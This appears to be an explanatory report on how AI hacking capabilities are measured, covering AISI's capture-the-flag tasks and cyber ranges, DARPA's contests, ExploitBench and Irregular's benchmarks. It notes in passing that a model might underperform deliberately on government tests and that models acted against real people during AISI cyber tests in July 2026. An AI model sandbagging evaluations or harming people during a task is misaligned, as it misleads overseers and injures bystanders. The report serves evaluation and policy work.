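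Models don't necessarily fail the tasks that take people longest. Six tasks in the suite should take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of these on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed a tight limit on how much text it could use. Yet it failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, presumably mostly on tasks that people can finish in less than eight hours. Neither the experience nor the time a person needs for a task reliably predicts whether a model will fail it.

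AISI does not seem to have published newer percentages for the expert tasks. In July 2026 it used the 70-task set to compare open-weight models with closed ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make over 40 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

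### What the format leaves out

A capture-the-flag task comes with a guarantee that there is something to find. Someone looking for flaws in real software has no such guarantee. They might spend weeks on a program that has no usable flaw, and they have to decide when to give up. The flag also makes it obvious when the task is finished. A high score may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do if someone gave it a large program and asked whether anything was wrong.

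However, real attackers can partly make up for this because they can often try many times, check for themselves whether an attempt has worked, and ignore the failures. This is why US AISI and UK AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench puzzles, while its average success rate on a single attempt was about 35%.

AISI acknowledges that most tasks, even at expert level, test one skill at a time. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit but argue that carefully chosen puzzles are still good stand-ins for real hacking. Some Cybench puzzles involve vulnerabilities found in real software.

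Evaluators can write puzzles that need several skills, but the results are harder to interpret. One of the British tasks in 2024 required knowledge of exploits, networks and operating systems. A model that failed it might have been weak in only one of these areas, and the score would not show which one.

Some skills hardly appear at all. The British tasks in the o1 test did not cover knowledge of critical national infrastructure or tricking people into giving away access, which is a common way into real networks. Only two tasks involved writing or using malicious code. A model could be dangerous in one of these areas without its score showing it.

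The puzzles, like "The Last Ones", have no defenders, so a method that would be easily detected scores the same as a stealthy one. Separately, the British institute found that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could warn users when a technique might trigger security alerts. That ability would help a real attacker but doesn't affect a capture-the-flag score.

Finally, a model that completes most of a puzzle scores zero, just like one that makes no progress. Zhang and colleagues split each Cybench task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, so that a model could earn partial credit.

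Results from another test show how much partial credit can affect a model's score. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and records how far they get towards a complete exploit. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it reached the final stage on none of the 41 but scored 32% for the earlier stages. It would have scored zero if only complete exploits had counted. The most capable models reached the final stage on about 20 of the 41.

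All-or-nothing scoring is a particular problem for a test meant to give a warning. A model one step short of solving a set of tasks looks harmless, and a small improvement can then raise its score sharply. This may partly explain why scores on AISI's expert tasks rose so quickly after April 2025. Having four levels helps, because officials can see models improving on the easier tasks before any model solves the hardest ones. But officials still can't see how close a model is to solving a particular hard task.

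These omissions can raise or lower scores. The tests are easier than real attacks in that there are no defenders and a solution is guaranteed to exist, so a model that scores well might still fail against a well-defended company. But the model also has to work alone, whereas a criminal could help it when it got stuck, so a model that scores poorly might still be very useful to a skilled attacker. US AISI and UK AISI suggested further tests in which an expert works with the model.

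### Comparing models over time

The best argument for capture-the-flag tasks is that evaluators can give old and new models the same test. AISI's chart for the two easier levels runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2022 to Mythos Preview, with the same limit on text throughout. AISI says it used the 70-task set in July 2026 "to enable historical comparisons". A fixed test can show change without being realistic, just as a footballer who can run twice as far on a treadmill as last year has probably become fitter.

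The comparisons also seem fairly robust. AISI checked its July results by running all 96 tasks with a limit 20 times higher. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so neither the choice of tasks nor the tighter limit had produced the result.

The record is shorter for the harder tasks. In AISI's first Mythos report, the chart of practitioner and expert results begins with models from August 2025. Those models were also allowed 20 times as much text as the models in the chart for the easier levels, so readers can't combine the two charts into a single history.

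Keeping the tasks fixed also has drawbacks. Cybench's puzzles are public, so newer models may have trained on their solutions. Fixed tasks also eventually become too easy. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 99% of its attempts at practitioner level, so only the expert tasks can distinguish it from a better model. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same problem across hacking benchmarks.

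## What did contests between automated hacking systems teach about scoring?

Anyone who tests hacking ability has to decide which results earn credit, and how much. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had to decide this for two contests between automated hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA published the rules and scores of both, so outsiders can check how well the scoring worked, which they can't do with the NSA's classified tests.

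### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed without human help in the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Each maintained its own copies of the same small network programs, which the organisers had written for the contest and filled with flaws. A system could repair its own copies and attack its rivals'. The contest lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The systems relied on older methods of analysing programs because today's language models did not exist yet.

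The organisers explain the scoring in Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), *House Rules*. For each program in each round, they multiplied three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The organisers multiplied three numbers, availability, security and evaluation, to score each round because they wanted a team to need all three skills to win. Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a repair slowed the program down or stopped parts of it from working. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation measured the team's own attacks, and rose from 1 for no successes to 2 for breaking into all six rivals' copies. A perfect round was worth 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

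DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million. Xandra won $1 million for second place and Mechanical Phish won $750,000 for third.

The next day Mayhem entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. Mike Walker, who ran the Grand Challenge, predicted that any finish "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the human contest, said Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams at times. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, blames technical problems and harder programs. The machines' final had around 100 programs, mostly easy or medium, while the human contest had perhaps a dozen. Mayhem's win over six other machines was a poor guide to how it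 compared with people.

### Why it paid to leave flaws alone

A team that repaired a program had to take it out of service for one round and scored nothing for it in that round. The organisers wanted to imitate the harm that downtime causes in real life, but the penalty gave teams a reason to leave their programs unrepaired.

Leaving aside points for attacking others, suppose a program stays in the contest for ten rounds. A team that repairs it immediately scores 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. A team that waits scores 20 if nobody attacks. If a rival breaks in during round four, the waiting team scores 2 in each of the first three rounds, 1 in round four, 0 in round five while it makes the repair, and 2 in each of the last five, for a total of 17.

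| Strategy | Nobody attacks | A rival breaks in from round four |
|---|---|---|
| Repair immediately | 18 | 18 |
| Repair only after an attack | 20 | 17 |
| Never repair | 20 | 13 |

Waiting for an attack before repairing a program gains a team two points if no attack comes and loses it one if an attack does, so waiting is better unless the chance of an attack is above two in three. In the final, rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs. Price and colleagues agree that teams would have scored more by repairing programs only after an attack.

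Some real organisations put off repairs to avoid downtime, but a single break-in can do them far more harm than a short shutdown. A hospital that knew its patient records were exposed would be foolish to wait for an attack before fixing the problem. In the contest, a system that was broken into lost half of one round's defensive points and suffered no lasting damage.

A system could also have scored well by doing nothing. The blogger fuzyll, who had played a small part in one team's early work, analysed DARPA's data in *the only winning move* (2016) and calculated that a system that never repaired or attacked anything would have scored about 258,500 points. That would have taken third place, ahead of Mechanical Phish's 254,452. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds and still won with 270,042. The estimate of 258,500 may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired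 programs might have worked against unrepaired ones.

The qualifying round avoided this problem because the organisers tried their own attacks on every repaired program, and a team scored zero if its repair stopped none of them. They dropped these attacks for the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, making prepared attacks useless. They later wrote that keeping the attacks might have given teams more reason to defend. fuzyll thought the design was sound and that the idle system's score mostly showed how hard the task was. Even so, third place was weak evidence of skill if an entrant with no skill could have taken it. Capture-the-flag tests of AI models are safer in this respect because a model that does nothing recovers no flags.

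The rules had other side effects. They did not penalize failed attacks, so a few teams launched attacks with little chance of working whenever they had nothing better. One team's random guess succeeded, but its system also replaced a working attack with a guess at least twice. Several teams hid back doors in their repaired programs in case a rival copied the programs.

The organisers' maxim was "you get what you measure", but they concluded that it only works if entrants know what is being measured. They had kept some details of the performance penalties vague, partly to stop teams from gaming them, so some teams misjudged the penalties.

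### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest was for systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. After a semifinal in August 2024, seven of 42 teams each received $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. Its authors include organisers and members of several finalist teams, including the winners. In the final, the systems ran for around 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

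The organisers planted 63 flaws in programs such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of them by hand, taking ideas from old flaws, so that language models could not have learned the answers in training. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) set these maximum scores:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists, usually by crashing the program | 2 |
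| A working repair | 6 |
| A correct verdict on someone else's bug report | 1 |
| Correctly matching a proof, a repair and a report | 7 |

Repairs earned more than proofs because they are more useful to the software's maintainers. The first three scores fell over time, to half their initial value by the deadline, and an incorrect match lost points. The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. The organisers kept this penalty small because they wanted teams to experiment. A volunteer maintainer would probably object much more strongly if half the reports were wrong.

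Even this mild penalty affected the ranking. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind. The prize was $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize with 392.8 points, compared with 219.4 for Trail of Bits.

In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). AI models improved a lot in the year between the two rounds, but the contest also changed. Teams had more freedom in how they ran their systems, and could now earn points for repairing flaws they had not proved. The percentages also combine the results of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system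 could do.

### What planted flaws can and can't show

When testers plant flaws, they know how many there are to find. Without that number, nobody could say whether the 54 found were nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction. But an incorrect count distorts the score. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86% even though the systems had found no more flaws.

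The percentage also depends on which flaws the organisers plant. When Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, they found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. The organisers had made many of the flaws easy to find because they wanted to test repairs. The same systems would have scored a lower percentage on harder flaws.

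Planted flaws may also look different from natural ones. DARPA's rules banned teams from searching for signs that the organisers had written a piece of code, which suggests the organisers thought such signs might exist. A few planted flaws carried a label containing the word "flag", and a system could repair those flaws by deleting them.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Nobody knows how many the systems missed. They repaired 12 of the 25 (48%), compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. The numbers are small and the flaws were in different programs, but they suggest that success on planted flaws may not carry over fully to natural ones.

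Repairs turned out to be hard to score automatically. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two standard AI repair tools. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 20 of 53 from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Attacks are easier to score, since a program can check for a flag.

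### Money, time and crashes

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each successful proof, repair, verdict or match, and puts total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successes. But if each of the seven teams had found, repaired and matched every planted flaw and judged all 13 bug reports correctly, the total would have been only about 1,400. The average therefore probably includes duplicates. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

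Dividing the total cost by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw. This overstates the cost for one system, because seven teams were paying to find many of the same flaws. Still, $152 and $6,600 are very different estimates of what an attacker might pay to find a new flaw.

Spending limits caused less trouble than time and reliability. Anything a team submitted after exceeding its budget would not have counted, but five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language-model budget. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and preparing Wireshark for testing used up most of that. The system therefore missed at least one repair that one of its own tools could make in the laboratory.

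The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques, but using them reliably, would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta also spent more, at roughly $260 per point, compared with the $181 that Trail of Bits (2025) reported. The effects of money and reliability are hard to separate, because a system also stops spending when it fails.

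A crashing scaffold could lower a capable model's score in a government test in the same way.

### ExploitBench and graded credit

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could prove a flaw existed by crashing the program, which is only an early step toward taking control of it. ExploitBench, the set of 41 known Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, measures how far beyond a crash a model can get.

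*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 achievements at five levels. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the sandbox (a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do), gain access beyond the sandbox, and take full control of the target program. A marking program runs each attack and checks what it does, so a model can't earn credit by claiming success. For the first two levels, the program checks which code ran and compares the faulty version of the target with the repaired one. For the higher levels, it relies mainly on challenges that change at random.

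Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 steps per attempt. This table shows how many of the 41 flaws five of the models took to each level:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
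| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test's only flag had been for full control, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero. Graded credit shows that Haiku 4.5 could rarely trigger a flaw, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often reached the sandbox but got no further. Officials could learn from this that the sandbox was still stopping those three models, and watch for the first signs of a model getting past it.

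Partial credit also shows effects that a single flag would miss. When Lee and Brumley added prompts during the attempts to keep models on track, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because of technical failures. Neither model took full control with or without the prompts.

An average of partial credit is easy to misread, however. When the two governments' institutes ran the test in July 2026, the leading American models scored 76.2% but took full control on only 20 of the 41 flaws, or 49%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Officials need both figures, because a reader who saw only the first might think the models succeeded three times out of four.

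Lee and Brumley limit the number of steps because a limit on money or hours would penalise models that are expensive or slow. With the same step limit, an average attempt cost $204 for Mythos Preview and $0.81 for Haiku 4.5. A step limit allows a fair comparison of skill, but criminals have to pay for their attempts, so a comparison at equal cost would also help someone estimate the threat.

The test gives models both a description of each flaw and its official fix, which show them where to look. It therefore doesn't measure whether they can find new flaws.

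### Irregular's test on real systems

Irregular, one of the companies that helped AISI write its advanced tasks, released a benchmark in late June 2026 that does test discovery. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the targets are real phones, databases and other widely used products with their normal defences on. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular sets the goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model's starting access, tools and budget. A hidden flag or similar marker shows whether the model reached the goal.

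This design gives up the main advantage of planted flaws, because the testers don't know how hard a task is or whether it has a practical solution. Irregular predicts each task's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it, then revises the estimate after seeing how models do. It also gives credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal. Experts have to judge some of this progress, so the marking is less mechanical than in ExploitBench.

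Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its deployment safeguards off, solved 19 of 197 tasks in a new set. It solved all 22 self-contained tasks in an older set at least once, so the new set left much more room for improvement.

The 19 successes are strong evidence because each was a break-in to a current, widely used system. The 178 failures are much harder to interpret because, unlike in tests with planted flaws, testers don't know whether the model missed something.

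Real systems also change. A task may become harder after a company repairs a flaw, or easier after somebody publishes the flaw. Irregular therefore says that testers should compare models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. That would make it difficult to build a long record of progress like the one AISI has from its fixed tasks.

### What changes when a low score is useful

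Entrants in DARPA's contests could win up to $4 million, and they spent months improving their systems to score as high as possible. The organisers mainly had to guard against inflated scores, and their rules banned teams from exploiting loopholes or tampering with the contest.

Unlike a contest team, a developer in a voluntary government test could face a government review, and perhaps pressure to restrict its model, if the model scores high. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that leading companies were already pushing back on the government's largely ad hoc testing. A low score could save a company time and trouble, and the company could get one without cheating by putting less effort into the scaffold. The model might also underperform deliberately.

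Developers have reasons to want high scores too. Security companies and government agencies want to buy models that are good at finding flaws, and a developer that hides a dangerous ability risks a scandal when somebody else discovers it. OpenAI worked with Irregular on a test that found serious flaws in real products. Testers can't assume that developers always try to score low or always try to score high.

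The lessons about planted flaws and graded credit apply well to voluntary government evaluations because they concern the tasks and don't depend on the entrant's motives. Openness is a less transferable lesson, since an explanation of the scoring that helps a contest entrant aim for the right thing could help a reluctant developer avoid a review.

Reliability may be a bigger problem in voluntary tests than it was in the contests. Before the AI Cyber Challenge final, DARPA held three unscored practice rounds, which organisers and teams used to find and fix faults. Teams had every reason to report faults that lost them points, but a developer would have less reason to complain if its model got a low score because the government's scaffold kept crashing.

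Low scores in a contest are also easier to believe. Mayhem's builders wanted it to win at DEF CON, so its last-place finish was fairly good evidence that it couldn't yet match the best human teams, even allowing for its technical problems. A low score in a voluntary test is weaker evidence unless the testers can show that someone tried just as hard to get a high one.

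## What do simulated network attacks add?

Capture-the-flag puzzles and planted flaws mostly test one skill at a time. A real intruder might get into one machine, find a password there, use it to reach a second machine, and carry on like this for days before reaching anything valuable. AISI built its cyber ranges to find out whether a model can do all of this by itself.

Ranges are the third stage in AISI's testing. The institute began in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window, then moved on to capture-the-flag tasks. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that testers often have only a short time with an unreleased model, so they decided early on to rely on automated tests. Ranges are also automated, but a single attempt can last many hours.

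Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives a similar reason for testing whole attacks. It says models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes, and it concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. But if models are worse at whole attacks than at the separate parts, separate tests should overstate the danger, at least from models working alone.

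Some simple arithmetic shows why long attacks are hard. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each one and has to stop at its first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real attacks are less strict than this, since a model can usually retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. But the table shows how a model can solve nearly every short task and still fail most long attacks, and how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of attacks it finishes. That number can therefore jump as suddenly as an all-or-nothing puzzle score.

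### The two older ranges

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network with four sections, called subnets. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and its goal is to steal data from a protected database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack's 32 steps fall into nine milestones, which let testers see how far a model got before it failed.

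The scaffold is fairly simple. It gives the model standard security tools and shortens the record of earlier work when it gets too long for the model to read at once. Without a shortened record, a model might lose track of what it had learned about the network.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. These systems run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water plant, so an attack on one could cause physical damage as well as expose data. The model has to get through office-style computers before it can reach the industrial equipment.

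Failures on "Cooling Tower" are hard to interpret because a model must get through ordinary computers before it can attack the industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck among the ordinary computers and did not complete the range, so the result is very little evidence of how well it could have attacked the industrial equipment. Separate tasks would have tested both skills, because failing one would not have stopped the model from attempting the other.

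### How far the models got

Before April 2026, no model had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed an average of 16 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of its ten attempts. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of its lead came from the three successful attempts.

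OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. The Decoder reported that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while a later post from AISI gives three of ten.

The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. AISI points out that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, so a government that tests an early version may underestimate the one customers eventually use.

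All these attempts had a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that models would have done better with more.

### Why ten attempts can't rank similar models

Ten attempts are far too few to rank Mythos Preview, which succeeded three times, above GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice.

Think of each model as having a true success rate, meaning the share of attempts it would win if AISI could run the test thousands of times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of this rate. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. These are the intervals for "The Last Ones", using the standard exact method and assuming that the attempts are independent:

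| Model | Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for two and three successes overlap almost completely. If two models both had a true success rate of 25% and made ten attempts each, one would outscore the other about four times in five.

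Even the rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but that conclusion also depends on its success on "Cooling Tower" and its stronger results elsewhere.

The average number of steps completed is more informative, because a failed attempt that reaches step 25 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. But this measure counts every step equally, even though some are harder than others. A model might complete ten easy steps in a few minutes and then spend hours on the eleventh.

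Testers would need roughly 300 attempts per model to reliably tell a 20% success rate from a 30% one. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost $85, and at that price 300 attempts would cost about $25,000. A government could afford this, but the attempts would take up computing power and staff time during the testers' short period of access.

Officials looking for a warning don't need to know which of two similar models is slightly better, so measuring the difference may not be worth the trouble. A single genuine success shows that a model can carry out the attack. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the difference between 20% and 30% would matter little to an attacker who could keep trying.

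Whether an attacker could keep trying depends on the target. Failed attempts on a real network might alert the company, which could then shut the attacker out. But the attacker might not have to start over each time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy institute RAND, reports that one AI model built on progress a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. AISI's attempts are independent of one another, so its success rates don't include this advantage.

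### What an undefended network can't show

After the first Mythos Preview test, AISI concluded that the model, once given network access, could by itself attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Each part of that conclusion reflects a feature of the range. The network has only about 20 machines, whereas a large company may have many thousands. It has a planted attack route, and it has no defenders, defensive software, or penalties for setting off alarms.

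"The Last Ones" doesn't penalize noisy attacks, so the range could rank two models in the wrong order for attacks on guarded networks. On a guarded network, a model that tries every possible way in might get caught within minutes, while a more cautious one would do better.

The starting point also leaves out getting into the network, an important part of many attacks, perhaps done by tricking an employee into revealing a password. A criminal could do this part and then hand over to a model, so the result is still relevant to attacks in which people and models work together, but it is weaker evidence about a model acting alone.

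Many small organisations have no security team and are slow to install updates, so a test without defenders may be fairly realistic for them. The result is much less informative about a bank whose staff monitor its network day and night.

RAND thinks cyber evaluations should go beyond puzzles and passive targets to include active defenders. By April 2026, AISI had similarly warned that undefended tests would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the best models. It said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

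### Zero Energy

AISI has since built several harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports results from the hardest one. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

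The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network's defences include protected internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators, and software that automatically looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The model's only instruction is to gain administrative control of the research section.

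The biggest change is that AISI did not plant a route through the network. The builders had tried to make it secure, so any way in would be unintended. Failures would therefore have been hard to interpret, as with Irregular's tests on real products.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards turned off:

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
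| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed attempts | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

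These results are much clearer than those from "The Last Ones". The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from 74% to 100%, so GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly succeeds most of the time under these conditions. The success rates can't show which Astra model is better, but the newer one typically took about a third as long and cost less than half as much.

The headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It would be better to compare this with human attackers on the same network than with the five months AISI spent building the range, as some coverage did. Thesis9 points out that such coverage compares breaking into a network with building one.

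AISI was also struck that both Astra models succeeded by forming and testing hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, and by building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour suggests that the models were doing more than applying methods learned in training. This matters because a real network has no planted route for a model to recognise.

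OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target. AISI says its results support the rating. This is a stronger conclusion than AISI could draw about Mythos Preview in April, which was limited to weakly defended networks.

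### How much harder was it?

AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than "The Last Ones" but can't say exactly how much harder. A mistake in the network's setup makes this more difficult to judge, because it gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models still had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

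Models in "The Last Ones" also start with some access, so the mistake probably matters less for comparing the two ranges than for judging whether the models could have broken into Zero Energy from outside. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

The defences were also incomplete. No human security team or AI system investigated the automatic protection's alerts or responded to them. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The test therefore showed that the models could get past a fairly well-built network's passive defences, but not whether they could avoid a team trying to stop them.

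Zero Energy also differs from most company networks because it is small, has no real users, and does not use the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. These differences could make an attack easier or harder, since an intruder has fewer machines to search but also fewer forgotten accounts and careless employees to exploit. Unlike real attackers, the models had no internet access. This restriction helps prevent a repeat of the July 2026 incident that AISI (2026) reported, in which models acted against real people during AISI's cyber tests.

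AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve them. That is reasonable for attacks inside Zero Energy, but less so for attacks on real companies, where an active security team might have stopped some of the 12 that succeeded.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The range can still show whether other companies' models have caught up, and AISI plans to test some of them. But a better model than GPT-6.2 Astra could not improve on its success rate, only on its speed and cost.

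## How far can a test understate what a model can do?

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy 12 times, which proved that it could break into that network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there leave open whether it could too, because a model can fail any capability test if the test does not elicit an ability it has.

### What ten failures can rule out

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of completing an attack on every attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 5% if p is 26%. By the usual statistical standard of 95% confidence, ten failures therefore rule out a true success rate above about 26%, but nothing lower. The limit falls slowly as testers add attempts:

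| Failures in a row | Highest success rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% per attempt, UK AISI and CAISI had about a 35% chance of seeing no successes in those ten attempts. They would then have had much less reason to warn that the model could attack small networks.

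Low success rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. A criminal who can make 100 attempts needs a success rate of only 0.7% to have an even chance of getting in. Testers would need to see more than 400 failures in a row to rule out a rate that high. AISI paid $85 for a full attempt with an Opus model, so that many attempts would cost about $37,000.

More attempts help only if the failures are due to chance. If a model fails every time because it runs out of tokens, it will probably fail the next 300 attempts for the same reason. The testers would have very strong evidence of what the model can do with that token budget, but very little evidence of what it could do with a larger one.

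### Token budgets

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to give models larger token budgets, because most models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular had given older and newer models unusually large budgets on some of their private tasks, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

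Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. At the same pace, going from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Testers can therefore keep finding a little more ability, but each improvement takes many more tokens than the last.

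The budgets in this study were still affordable. An average attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so ten attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost around $10,000. Irregular suggests also looking at the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls at first as the token budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success gives a good idea of what a cost-conscious criminal could do, though a government willing to pay more per success could do more.

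A test with a token limit most understates a model's ability on long tasks, because the model can run out of tokens before it finishes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the tokens that models needed with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. No model completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who set a 10-million-token limit would have concluded that none of them could do it.

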